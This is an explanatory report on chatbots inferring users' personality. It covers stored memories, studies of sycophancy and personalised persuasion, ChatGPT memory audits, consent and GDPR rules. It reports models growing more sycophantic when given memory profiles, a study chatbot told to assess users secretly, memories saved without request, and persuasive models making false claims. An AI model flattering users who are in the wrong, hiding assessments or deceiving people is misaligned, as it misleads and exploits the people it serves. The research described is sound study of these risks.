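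The memory version also seems to have drawn out more personal information. Between the first and last conversations, the number of personal disclosures rose by about 0.6 in the group without personalisation and by about 1.0 in the memory group. Yet the memory group did not rate their conversations as more intimate. If the result holds up, a chatbot with memory collects more material for inferring personality without its users feeling they have opened up. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the difference between the groups' averages narrowly missed statistical significance.

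After the five days, people in the memory group and the group without personalisation felt less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice than before. The survey group did not show this decline. But every group used a chatbot, so the study cannot show that the chatbots caused the decline.

The participants in these studies supplied the information about themselves. Akbulut and colleagues instructed the chatbots not to speculate beyond it, and they call inferred attributes an important gap. If someone in the survey group had described herself as sociable, for example, the chatbot would not have treated her as shy.

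### Stored context and agreement with the user

In research on language models, sycophancy means excessive agreement or flattery. Jain and colleagues tested whether models become more sycophantic when they know more about the user. They took ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only cases where the forum had decided that the poster did. They rewrote each one so that any student could have asked it, then gave it to five models. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers, and its classifications matched the majority of three human judges in 81.5% of a sample of cases.

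Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a student's two weeks of conversations, and with a memory profile (a summary of the student that a model had extracted from those conversations). The students had sent 90 messages on average.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
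| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

Gemini 2.5 Pro sided with the user in fewer than a third of these cases without a memory profile, and in roughly three quarters with one. This matters for personality labels because chatbots often store them in such profiles.

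But the models may not have been responding to the students' personalities. When Jain and colleagues filled the context with unrelated, computer-generated conversations, sycophancy still rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro. How often a model sided with a student did not depend significantly on how accurately it had described the student's personality. The memory profiles also came with an instruction to personalise, which may itself make a model more agreeable. A chatbot could therefore become more agreeable even after storing an incorrect personality label.

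The students also rated, from 1 to 4, how closely explanations of government policies matched their own views. Here, giving the model their conversations made no significant difference overall. The match improved only where the model had correctly worked out the student's politics. A very accurate understanding raised the rating by about 0.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.24 for GPT-4.1 mini, compared with cases where the model had made no guess.

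All five models date from 2025, and the result for GPT-5.1 suggests that the problem can be avoided. It matters because, in experiments that Akbulut and colleagues cite, sycophantic advice reduced people's intentions to act considerately in conflicts with others.

### Persuasion and the example of Cambridge Analytica

A company or campaign may also use a personality label to change what someone buys or believes. Cambridge Analytica, which worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign among many others, made this idea famous. Its chief executive claimed it could infer voters' personalities from online data and exploit their psychological weaknesses. The company closed in 2018 after investigations in several countries. Its effect is hard to establish, and its early claims were most likely exaggerated, according to *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative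 artificial intelligence* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024).

Later experiments have tested the idea more carefully, but they measure success in different ways. Some use people's ratings of how persuasive a message is, others measure changes in opinion, and a few measure behavior, such as how much people donate. These outcomes are only loosely related, so people can rate a message as persuasive without being persuaded by it. Simchon and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which ratings of persuasiveness correlated with attitudes or intentions at 0.41.

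### How people rate messages that match their personality

The most favourable evidence comes from ratings. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) tested pairs of iPhone ads that GPT-3 wrote for opposite ends of a trait, such as one for extraverts and one for introverts. People said which ad in each pair they found more effective, then filled in a 30-item Big Five questionnaire. Another study did the same with sneaker ads written by a version of ChatGPT.

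The table shows how much more, in standard deviations, people preferred the ad aimed at high scorers when their trait score was one standard deviation higher.

| Trait | iPhone, 120 people | iPhone, 471 people | Sneakers, 192 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Agreeableness | −0.17 (not significant) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

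Matching content to personality worked fairly consistently for openness and extraversion but not at all for agreeableness. The effects were smaller when Matz and colleagues repeated the iPhone study with more people, which is common when the first sample is small. In the repeat, they told some participants that an AI had written the ads to suit different personalities, but this made no significant difference, so disclosure may offer little protection.

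Introverts who preferred the ad for introverts may simply have disliked the one for extraverts, so Matz and colleagues also compared personalised ads with generic ones. They invited back 297 people whose questionnaire scores they already had, and ChatGPT wrote ads for each person's most unusual trait. People who saw the personalised ad for a weekend in Rome rated it 0.43 points higher on a 7-point scale than other people rated a generic one. For sneakers, the difference was not significant.

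Simchon and colleagues tested whether people rate political ads higher when the ads match their openness, the only trait studied. In four studies, the first with 440 people and the others with about 800 each, participants rated ten ads on a scale from 1 to 5. For real Facebook ads, the rating fell by 0.07 to 0.08 points for every standard deviation by which the ad's openness score differed from the participant's. For ads that ChatGPT had rewritten to suit high or low openness, it fell by 0.03 points. With GPT-3, the drop was 0.01 points and narrowly missed statistical significance.

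Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects matter when a campaign reaches many people. In their simulation, replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000. The simulation counts people as persuaded when their rating of the ad crosses the middle of the scale. It does not estimate how many would change their minds or their votes.

Newer work suggests that the topic can matter more than the reader. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) tested messages about smartwatches and flu vaccination that GPT-4 wrote in Chinese for people high or low in openness or conscientiousness. In the first study, with 189 participants, only one of the four combinations of topic and trait showed a matching effect. Conscientious people preferred the vaccination message written for conscientious people more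 strongly than less conscientious people did, by about 0.7 standard deviations.

Participants as a whole preferred the vaccination message written for people low in openness, whatever their own personality. This preference was 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations from neutral, stronger than any matching effect. A plain, traditional tone apparently suits messages about vaccines. In the later studies, matching effects became more robust when all versions covered the same core features of the product or action. Xu and colleagues conclude that earlier messages had differed in substance as well as style, which may have hidden the effect of personality.

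### Whether tailored messages change opinions

Several larger experiments measured opinions and found little or no benefit from tailoring. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had 8,587 Americans read messages of about 200 words that GPT-4 wrote on one of four political issues. Some messages used the reader's real attributes, such as age, religion and party, while others used false attributes or none. A control group read nothing.

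| Message | Shift in opinion compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Tailored to the reader's real attributes | 4.83 points |
| Tailored to false attributes | 3.12 points |
| Not tailored | 6.20 points |

The generic message had the largest effect, although its lead over the correctly tailored one was not statistically significant. Giving GPT-4 nine attributes instead of one did not help either. One possible reason is that the model wrote for a stereotype of each group, which can put off its actual members. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agree with their critics that the result does not rule out AI improving personalised persuasion, since they tested only one model and one way of prompting it.

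*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customised political messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is by far the largest test. In its three experiments, 76,977 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. To personalise the conversations, the researchers gave the models each person's initial opinion and reasons for it. They also trained some models on these data along with demographic and political information.

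Personalisation increased the shift in opinion by an average of 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point. The average shift was 9.4 points, so nearly all of the persuasion would have happened without personalisation. Instructing a model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points more than a basic instruction to persuade, although the most persuasive models made more false claims under that instruction.

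Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, seemed to find a much larger benefit. Their 900 participants debated a social or political question online for about ten minutes, against either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people without it. Odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a probability of

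1.812 / (1 + 1.812) ≈ 0.644

so GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties.

This often-quoted figure combines two differences, because the opponent was an AI and also had personal information. Isolating the effect of personalisation requires comparing GPT-4 with and without that information. The original article reported this difference as significant (*P* = 0.04), but in September 2026 Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* that they had made a calculation error and that the correct value is 0.07. The estimated increase in the odds is 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so personalisation may have helped a great deal or not at all.

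These results do not directly contradict those of Matz and Simchon and their colleagues. The experiments that measured opinions tailored messages to demographic data and existing attitudes, while the more favourable ones tailored them to personality and asked for ratings. The difference in results could therefore mean that personality is a better basis for tailoring or just that ratings are easier to influence. An experiment that compared how personality-matched and generic messages affect opinions would help to settle this. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey since extended to studies from 2025, also describes the findings on political targeting as mixed.

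### What people pay and donate

Effects on behaviour are even less certain. Matz and colleagues asked people how much they would pay but did not record actual purchases. People who saw the personalised ad for Rome said they would spend $117 more than those who saw a generic one. The confidence interval for this effect extends almost to zero, and when the same people rated both ads the difference was only $58. In another experiment, 320 people each saw one iPhone ad. Matching the ad to their extraversion clearly raised its ratings (by 0.25 standard deviations) but had almost no effect on the price they would pay (0.04 standard deviations).

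April 2026 research on charitable donations is also divided. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of appeals tailored to people's demographic group. The tailored appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one study, and appeals tailored to the wrong group did worse than generic ones in both. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments that varied a chatbot's own personality and emotional language as it asked for donations. People's trust and empathy changed, but their donations did not consistently change.

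The best-known evidence on real purchases is older. In 2017, Matz and other colleagues published field experiments in which tailored Facebook ads reached more than 3.5 million people. They inferred extraversion and openness from people's Facebook likes. Matching ads brought up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or generic ones. Critics pointed out that Facebook's software had influenced who saw each ad, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Few people buy after seeing a single ad, so a 50% increase could mean three buyers among 10,000 viewers instead of two.

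### How errors in the inferred score weaken the effect

Most of the experiments on personality used questionnaire scores. A chatbot that infers personality has less accurate scores to work with, so the benefit of matching should be smaller. Suppose that a person whose questionnaire score is one standard deviation above average rates a matching ad β standard deviations higher. If inferred scores correlate with questionnaire scores at *r*, people whose *inferred* score is one standard deviation above average have questionnaire scores only *r* standard deviations above average. Their ratings should therefore be higher by only

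*r* × β

The table applies this to the larger iPhone study's effect of 0.29 for extraversion, using the extraversion correlations from Peters and colleagues' three chatbots.

| Source of the extraversion score | *r* | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 1 | 0.29 |
| Chatbot told to assess personality | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Chatbot told to get acquainted | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary assistant | 0.09 | 0.03 |

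About nine tenths of the effect disappears when the scores are inferred from ordinary requests for help. Detecting what remains takes a much larger experiment. For an 80% chance of finding an effect, an experiment needs about 90 people if the effect is 0.29, but about 11,500 if it is 0.026, the unrounded figure in the last row. The estimated loss assumes that errors in the inferred scores are unrelated to how people respond to ads. The loss will be smaller if software picks up something relevant that the questionnaire misses, such as a person's current mood or taste in language.

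A wrong label can also make a message worse than if the system had known nothing. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, messages tailored to false attributes moved opinions by 3.08 points less than generic ones. Suppose that a wrong personality label costs as much, and that 65% of labels are right, as with the best of Peters and colleagues' chatbots. For tailoring to break even with a generic message, a correctly tailored message would have to gain

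0.35 × 3.08 / 0.65 ≈ 1.7 points

Getting someone's personality wrong may do less damage than getting their religion or party wrong, which would lower this threshold. But even with accurate information about people's opinions and backgrounds, no personalisation method in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments gained more than 1 point.

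## Consent and privacy when a conversation is also an assessment

Most of the experiments on personality-matched messages used questionnaires, so participants at least knew they were describing themselves. Ruth, who asked a travel chatbot for a quiet weekend, agreed to exchange messages about a trip but had no warning that the chatbot would also use them to assess her.

Someone who fills in a questionnaire sees every question and can skip one or answer it less than candidly. Ruth could not decline to say whether she was introverted, because nobody asked her. She chose to mention that she wanted no crowds, but she could not know what the software would infer from that.

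Ruth also could not foresee how her words would be used later. A company that keeps the transcript can use it to set the tone of a wedding speech, choose an advertisement or assess a job application. It can also score the same words again years later, with a better model and for traits nobody had in mind during the conversation.

One objection to requiring consent is that people judge each other's personalities all the time without asking. This is more convincing for small adjustments within one conversation, such as a calmer tone for someone who seems worried, than when a company saves the judgement or uses it for another purpose. A hotel receptionist may decide within a minute that a guest is shy, and few people would consider that a breach of consent. But the receptionist doesn't store a score, and the guest can see who is forming the impression and guess what it is for.

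### A chatbot with instructions to hide the assessment

The most accurate of the three chatbots that Peters and colleagues tested had an instruction to rate its users secretly: "under no circumstances let them know you are evaluating them". The instruction also barred the chatbot from giving users any feedback on their personalities.

The participants gave informed consent to take part in a study and knew they would talk to an AI, but the researchers did not tell them what the study was about. The researchers asked them for a real and meaningful exchange and warned that responses could not be used otherwise. Participants received the personality questionnaire only after the 15 messages, and it may have given some of them a clue about the study's purpose. The paper does not mention whether the researchers later told them that GPT-4 had scored their conversations.

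Users rated the hidden assessment no worse than an ordinary friendly chat, but they did not know about the assessment when they rated it, so their ratings do not measure whether they would have accepted it. To find out, the researchers would have had to explain what GPT-4 had done and then ask again.

The experiment also had no version in which the chatbot asked the same questions openly, so the higher accuracy may have come entirely from better questions and not from the secrecy.

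GPT-4 also scored the users of the other two chatbots from saved transcripts, so a conversation can become an assessment after it ends, even if the chatbot did nothing unusual during it. Peters and colleagues recommend that companies disclose the inferences their chatbots make. Developers can also set up a chatbot to draw out personal details, and Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found in *Power of Words* that users did not notice when developers did this.

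### What ChatGPT remembered about its users

Outsiders rarely see what data a chatbot company keeps about people. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines data donated by 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had each held at least 100 conversations. The users requested copies of their data under European data protection law.

The researchers looked for every entry ChatGPT had written to its memory and found 2,050, from 65 of the 80 people. Those 65 people averaged about 32 entries each.

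| Finding | Share of entries | How the researchers classified the entries |
|---|---|---|
| Saved without a detected request | 96% | searched the user's message for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget" |
| Personal data | 28% | had GPT-4o apply the legal definition |
| Specially protected data, such as health | 7% | had GPT-4o apply the legal definition |
| Psychological content | 52% | had GPT-4o look for seven kinds of mental state |

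A word search can miss a request such as "From now on, call me Sam" and can mistake "Do you remember the 1998 World Cup?" for one. The first figure is still probably about right, since a later audit with a more flexible search in four languages found 95%. Saving details unasked did not break OpenAI's stated rules, since the company said on its help page that ChatGPT might keep useful information without a request. But it also said that it trained ChatGPT not to do this with sensitive information, yet 35% of the participants had health information in their ChatGPT memories.

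The figure for personal data is less certain. Two of the researchers checked 100 entries by hand. They agreed with each other 88% of the time, but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time on average. Agreement of 74% is low for categories that are fairly rare. GPT-4o found no personal data in 72% of all entries and no specially protected data in 93%. Someone who answered "no" every time would therefore have agreed with it on

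(72% + 93%) / 2 = 82.5%

of the judgements.

The two researchers agreed with each other on psychological content 96% of the time and with GPT-4o 93% of the time. Most of the seven categories are rare, which makes high agreement easier to reach. The definition of psychological content was also very broad. Of the entries that met it, 73% recorded a desire, which included preferences and goals, so a note that someone wants to learn Spanish would count. Only 14% recorded an emotion. The 52% therefore does not mean that half the entries described anyone's personality.

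### How closely the notes followed what people said

Dash and colleagues calculated the share of words in each memory that also appeared in the user's messages or in earlier memories. The average was 84%, a narrower finding than their report that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what users had said. When they compared each memory only with the message that triggered it, the average fell to 47%.

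Word overlap between a saved note and the user's message is weak evidence that the note is true. Suppose a user writes, "My sister is afraid of flying", and ChatGPT saves "User is afraid of flying." Four of the note's five words appear in the message, but the note is about the wrong person.

In their other, more informative test, the researchers had GPT-4o judge whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. In one weakly supported case, a user had asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT had noted that the user likes Nirvana. Some entries looked unsupported only because they came from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not see.

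At 32 notes per person, a 9% rate would mean about three doubtful notes per user. That is good accuracy for a notebook, but one wrong note can affect many later replies.

### Why "fears failure" is not a trait score

One memory recorded that a user had a fear of failure, particularly about major career decisions. This resembles an assessment of neuroticism, but the memory ties a feeling to one part of life, while a neuroticism score of 3.8 covers many situations and allows a comparison with other people. Someone can dread choosing a career and still be calmer than most people about money, health and exams.

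Dash and colleagues place such notes between passing states and lasting traits. Psychologists call this middle level "characteristic adaptations", meaning the goals, worries and plans through which a person deals with particular circumstances. Software would have to make a further inference to get from the note to a trait, which would introduce more errors.

However, the note may be more sensitive than the score. A seller of career coaching would learn little about what to write from a neuroticism score, but could base the opening sentence of a pitch almost entirely on the note "Fears failure in career decisions."

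### Passing symptoms and lasting records

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), a larger audit, looked for health information in 7,051 memory logs from 766 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It found no request behind 95% of the memory updates, using a search that allowed for spelling mistakes. In the researchers' own tests, ChatGPT did not show the "memory updated" notice every time it saved something.

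Meta's Llama 3.3 classified the logs and assigned 41% of them to a category of health information. That figure is probably too high, because 62% of these logs were assigned to a category for details such as age, gender or occupation that people mention alongside a health question. Llama also gave 82% of all logs the lowest risk score, which it was instructed to use only for logs without personal health data. By that measure, at most 18% of the logs contained such data.

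The examples show how a temporary complaint can become a lasting description. People had asked about a few days of illness, and the memory recorded that a user "experiences a persistent dry cough". Inferring introversion from one tired weekend would be the same mistake. Zaman and Hoque do not count how often this happened, and they changed details in the examples to protect the users.

High-risk information made up about 3.6% of both the memory and the conversations. Symptoms made up 4% of health disclosures in memory, compared with 16% in the chats. Memory adds risk because it gathers the information in one place and carries it into unrelated conversations. A person who mentioned depression once, while asking about sick leave, may not want it to affect advice about a mortgage.

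Both audits examined an older version of ChatGPT's memory, which kept a list of separate notes. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, from June 2026, describes the new version. A background process draws on many conversations, combines what it finds and revises the result over time, without being asked. It can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to a statement about the past once the trip is over. This should reduce outdated notes, but a wrongly inferred trait has no end date to prompt a correction.

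The change also makes independent checks harder. Zaman and Hoque report that by September 2026, users saw a summary by default instead of the individual notes and that, as far as they knew, the data export no longer included the notes. Users can switch back to the older list. The 96% and 95% therefore describe a system that many people no longer use, and nobody has published comparable figures for its successor.

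### What anonymised chats still reveal

Companies and researchers often remove names and personal statements before they share chats. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested how much a model can still infer. They used the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in the same four countries. Llama 3.3 first removed messages in which people openly stated facts such as their age, gender or religion, then guessed each person's age group, gender and country from the remaining messages.

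The table shows how often it was right, calculated from the results for each group.

| | Llama 3.3 | Always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 81% | 43% |
| Gender | 76% | 66% |
| Age group (one of four) | 52% | 40% |

When the model got gender or country right, it usually settled on the answer within the first 5% of a person's messages. The country result calls for some caution because the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the researchers also removed place names, and a history written in Portuguese points to Brazil even without them.

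The model based many of its guesses on stereotypes, tending to take technical questions as a sign of a man, fluent English as a sign of an American and current interests as a sign of youth. As a result, it classified 165 of the 360 women as men and did not recognise any of the 59 people aged 45 or over as such. Anonymisation therefore neither hid the traits of people who fitted the stereotypes nor protected the others from false conclusions.

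The study did not test personality, but software that infers traits also relies on topics, wording and style, which remain after names are deleted. People also reveal a great deal about their inner lives without giving identifying facts. Llama found personal information in 34.5% of the original 1.24 million messages. About 12% of those messages concerned the writer's mental state, personality or mood, while fewer than 2% stated an age or a gender.

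### People who never joined the conversation

To get a good wedding speech from the chatbot, Ruth has to tell it about her sister. She might write that her sister worries about everything and once cancelled her own birthday party at the last minute. The chatbot now has material for assessing someone who may never have used it. The sister has not agreed to this, does not know that the description exists and has no settings page where she could find it.

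The same happens when someone pastes in a group chat and asks what a friend meant. A chatbot may also read messages that the user did not paste. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can draw on connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. An email that a friend wrote only for Ruth could therefore shape the chatbot's reply.

Software can also attribute one person's traits to another, as it did when it scored Farid on his neighbour's letters. Even privacy researchers find this hard to avoid. Zaman and Hoque instructed Llama to treat any symptom or drug as the user's own unless the user said otherwise, so it would treat a daughter as the patient if she asked about the side effects of her father's tablets without mentioning him.

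If users had to get permission from everyone they mentioned, a chatbot would be useless for most advice about family and work. A more practical rule would let the chatbot use what Ruth says about her sister to help with the speech, but not score the sister's personality or keep the description afterwards.

### Advertising and the sale of a chatbot company

Advertising gives companies a reason to reuse conversations. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the ads and posts they see. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT in the United States, and promised not to sell users' data to advertisers.

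A chatbot company can show an ad for boots to someone who asks about hiking boots without judging their personality. The privacy question changes if the company also estimates what kind of person is asking. Zaman and Garimella point out that the company would not need to track people across other websites to do this, because it could use their chats.

Of the Indian participants, 212 had also donated their Google and YouTube histories. For this group, Llama predicted age, education and voting preference best from the chats, while searches worked better for gender, religion and income. These results show what a company could infer, but they don't show that any advertising system does this.

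A promise not to sell data would not fully prevent leaks of personal information. If a company let advertisers target anxious users, an advertiser would learn that each person who clicked its ad had been classified as anxious, even if the company kept every conversation secret.

When a company is sold, its users' conversations can also be sold with it. Character.AI, a service on which people talk to AI characters, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. TechSpot reported that 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of user chats (*42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, November 2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026) that user data would move with the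 service, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

People on such a service may have confided in a character for years because they trusted the company that ran it. If that company is sold, the new owner could run personality assessments on old chats that the first owner used only to produce replies. A deletion date protects against this better than a promise about how chats will be used, because a buyer cannot assess chats that have already been deleted.

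### Asking before the assessment

The simplest remedy is for the chatbot to ask first. A useful request specifies which traits the chatbot would estimate, what evidence it would use, why, and how long it would keep the estimate. Ruth's chatbot could write: "I can estimate from this chat how outgoing and organised you are, and use that to choose your plan and pictures. I'd delete the estimate after this trip. Shall I?" If she says no, she should still get a travel plan.

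A system should ask for consent before it scores a personality trait. Zaman and Hoque propose showing a short notice beside the chat whenever the system saves a health detail, with buttons to undo or edit it. This would have helped many of the users in their audit, but the notice appears only after the system has made its inference.

A single consent switch for "personalisation" covers both remembering that a user is vegetarian and inferring that she is neurotic, and people may want the first without the second. Zaman and Hoque recommend separate controls, so that a user could let a chatbot remember her writing style but nothing about her health. Personality inference could have its own switch, off by default.

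If a chatbot asks people for consent to assess their personality, they may present themselves more favourably, as they do in job interviews. They may also click "yes" out of habit. Consent requests do not protect people from developers who never ask, and one person's consent does not cover anyone else, such as a sister.

### Seeing and deleting a label

A user can correct a label only if the system shows it. According to the October 2026 version of OpenAI's help page, the memory summary does not necessarily contain everything that ChatGPT may use, and the list of sources that can appear under a reply may not include every factor that shaped the reply.

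Deleting a saved memory from ChatGPT takes several steps. Suppose ChatGPT had saved a memory that Ruth is introverted. Choosing "Don't mention this again" would make it come up less often, but would not delete the source. To remove the memory fully, she would have to delete both it and the chat in which she first shared the information, then check archived chats, files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

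If Ruth turned memory off, her old chats would remain. If she later turned it back on, ChatGPT could create new memories from them and might infer the same thing about her. A temporary chat avoids this because it doesn't create or update memories. She would have to choose it before she started typing, and it would become an ordinary chat if she saved it afterwards.

None of these controls applies to an assessment that the system never records, as when a chatbot adapts to the user's personality within a single conversation.

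### Processing on the device

Zaman and Hoque suggest that a small model on the user's phone or laptop could examine a message before it leaves the device. The model could replace sensitive details with placeholders, ask the user before sending them, or mark the message "Do Not Store". For health questions, they propose running the whole chatbot locally. They did not build or test any of these ideas.

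Replacing a hospital's name with a placeholder hides the name, but it leaves the topics and style that Llama used to infer people's gender. A "Do Not Store" mark works only if the company honors it. Running everything on the device is the safest option because the conversation never leaves it, but the model has to be small enough to run there.

An app could also infer personality on the user's device and send only the result. Ruth's messages would stay private, but the company would still receive the label "introverted", which she never agreed to share.

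### Rewording the question

Dash and colleagues built a tool called Attribution Shield, which predicts what ChatGPT might remember from a message and suggests a less personal wording. It would turn "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" The user gets similar advice without saying the problem is her own.

The researchers adapted three openly available language models by fine-tuning them on messages from five users or by putting ten examples in the prompt. They then tested rewordings of about 36 messages that had led to memories.

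| Result | Fine-tuned | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| New wording less tied to the user, according to GPT-4o | 94.4% | 100% |
| New wording more private, according to two researchers | 100% | 95.8% |
| Answer still as useful, according to two researchers | 87% | 91% |

These results are encouraging, but the test was very small. The 94.4% figure represents 34 successes in 36 messages, with a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 98%. The judges also only compared each new wording with the original, and the researchers did not check whether ChatGPT would still have saved a note about the user. The test therefore does not show that rewording prevents ChatGPT from saving one.

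Rewording also works one message at a time, so a person who asks ten impersonal questions about quitting cannabis, all late at night, still reveals something. Some questions need personal details. In one of the paper's examples, a woman describes her weight, symptoms and a blood test, and asks about diabetes. A general question about symptoms would protect her privacy but leave out the facts that a good answer depends on. The rewording tool also has to read everything she types, so she must either trust whoever runs it or have a computer powerful enough to run it herself.

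### Adding misleading messages

All these remedies come too late for someone whose messages another party already holds. *CounterPersona* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2027) considers an employer that uses a worker's old emails to create a "skill", a set of instructions that lets an AI agent imitate how that person writes and decides. The worker cannot change the old emails but can add new ones.

CounterPersona works in four steps:

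1. **Infer the profile.** A language model reads the old messages and marks the person as high or low on ten personality traits and six communication habits.
2. **Reverse it.** A calm, polite person becomes volatile and blunt.
3. **Combine traits that fit together.** The system puts up to three of them into one sentence or one turn of a chat, so that a few messages can cover all 16.
4. **Write the messages.** A language model writes them, then revises them so that the behaviour looks like a habit instead of a bad day.

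The added text made up about a fifth of each person's records. Wang and colleagues tested ten fictional characters from a collection of chats and ten employees of Enron, an American energy company whose emails became public. Four programs created a profile of each person with and without the added messages. Three language models then rated the difference between the two profiles from 0 to 100.

| Added messages | Fictional characters | Enron employees |
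|---|---|---|
| Someone else's messages | 18 | 18 |
| Ordinary new messages | 24 | 20 |
| Messages written to differ from past behaviour | 20 | 22 |
| CounterPersona | 64 | 44 |

The effect was clearly weaker for real people's emails. Wang and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could filter out the added text, using one fictional character. When they told the programs to ignore unnatural or unsupported content, the average difference fell from 61 to 40, and for one program it fell to 11. An automatic filter that removed 77% of the added text still left a difference of 47, but it also removed 28% of the genuine messages.

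For the fictional characters, messages based on a randomly chosen personality produced a difference of 53, compared with 64 for the full method, which reverses the person's own traits. Much of the effect therefore comes from adding text with any strong personality.

Distorting a profile does not necessarily make a person safer. The old messages still contain the same facts, and an employer or insurer may act on the false traits. If Ruth filled her chat history with reckless, quarrelsome messages, the travel chatbot might stop calling her introverted and organised, but it would also give her worse travel plans. If she did the same in her work email, her colleagues would receive those messages.

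## What laws and company policies say about inferring personality

If Ruth lives in the European Union, its main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives her rights over the label "introverted", so she does not need to fill her chat history with misleading messages. The EU's AI Act prohibits a few uses of such labels. California's privacy law explicitly covers psychological inferences. Companies that sell access to language models also set rules for their customers.

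### Personality inference as profiling

The GDPR applies to personal data, which Advisera's *EU GDPR Chapter 1 Article 4* defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Article 4(4) defines profiling as automated processing of such data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their preferences, interests, reliability or behaviour. The examples do not include personality, but the list is open-ended.

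The standard guidance is the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), written by the EU's data protection authorities and revised in 2018. Under this guidance, processing counts as profiling if it is automated, uses personal data and aims to evaluate a person. Ruth's label meets all three conditions, and still would if an employee checked it afterwards. A note that she wants no crowds on this trip is probably not profiling, because it only records what she asked for.

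A company needs a legal basis for profiling. It might argue that the profile is necessary to fulfil its contract with the user, but the Working Party interprets necessity narrowly. An online shop needs a customer's address to deliver a parcel, but profiling the customer's tastes is not necessary, even if the small print mentions it. By the same reasoning, a travel chatbot needs Ruth's dates and budget but not her extraversion score.

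Consent is a safer basis if people understand exactly what they are agreeing to. The company can also rely on its legitimate interests if these outweigh the user's interests and rights. The balance depends on how detailed and comprehensive the profile is, how it affects the person and what safeguards exist. A company could fairly easily defend using a calmer tone for the rest of one chat, but it would find it much harder to defend five trait scores drawn from years of conversations.

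Reusing old chats for a new purpose may also require new consent. The Working Party describes an app that uses people's location to find nearby restaurants, then uses it to identify who gets home late and show them pizza adverts. The second use may be incompatible with the first. Much the same applies to a company that scores old travel chats to choose advertisements.

### Correcting an opinion

Ruth has a right to see the data behind her profile, the profile itself and any category the company has put her in. The company cannot refuse simply by calling its method a trade secret. Correcting the label "introverted" is harder, because it is a judgement that people can disagree about.

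The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017), in which a trainee accountant in Ireland had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The court ruled that both his answers and the examiner's comments were personal data. Opinions count as personal data if they relate to a person through their content, purpose or effect. A personality label can relate to Ruth in all three ways, since it describes her, is used to evaluate her and changes what she receives.

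However, the court did not let candidates use the right to correction to change wrong answers after the exam, because those answers accurately record what the candidate knew that day. The data would be inaccurate if, for example, the examiners had mixed up two candidates' scripts. Something very similar happened to Farid when the chatbot scored him on his neighbour's letters. Ruth's case is less clear, because the chatbot recorded her words correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from them.

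The Working Party applies the rights to correction and erasure both to the data used to build a profile and to the resulting score. But it also gives the example of a doctor's computer that puts a patient in a group with a high risk of heart disease. That classification may be statistically correct even if the patient never becomes ill, though the patient can still add a statement with further information.

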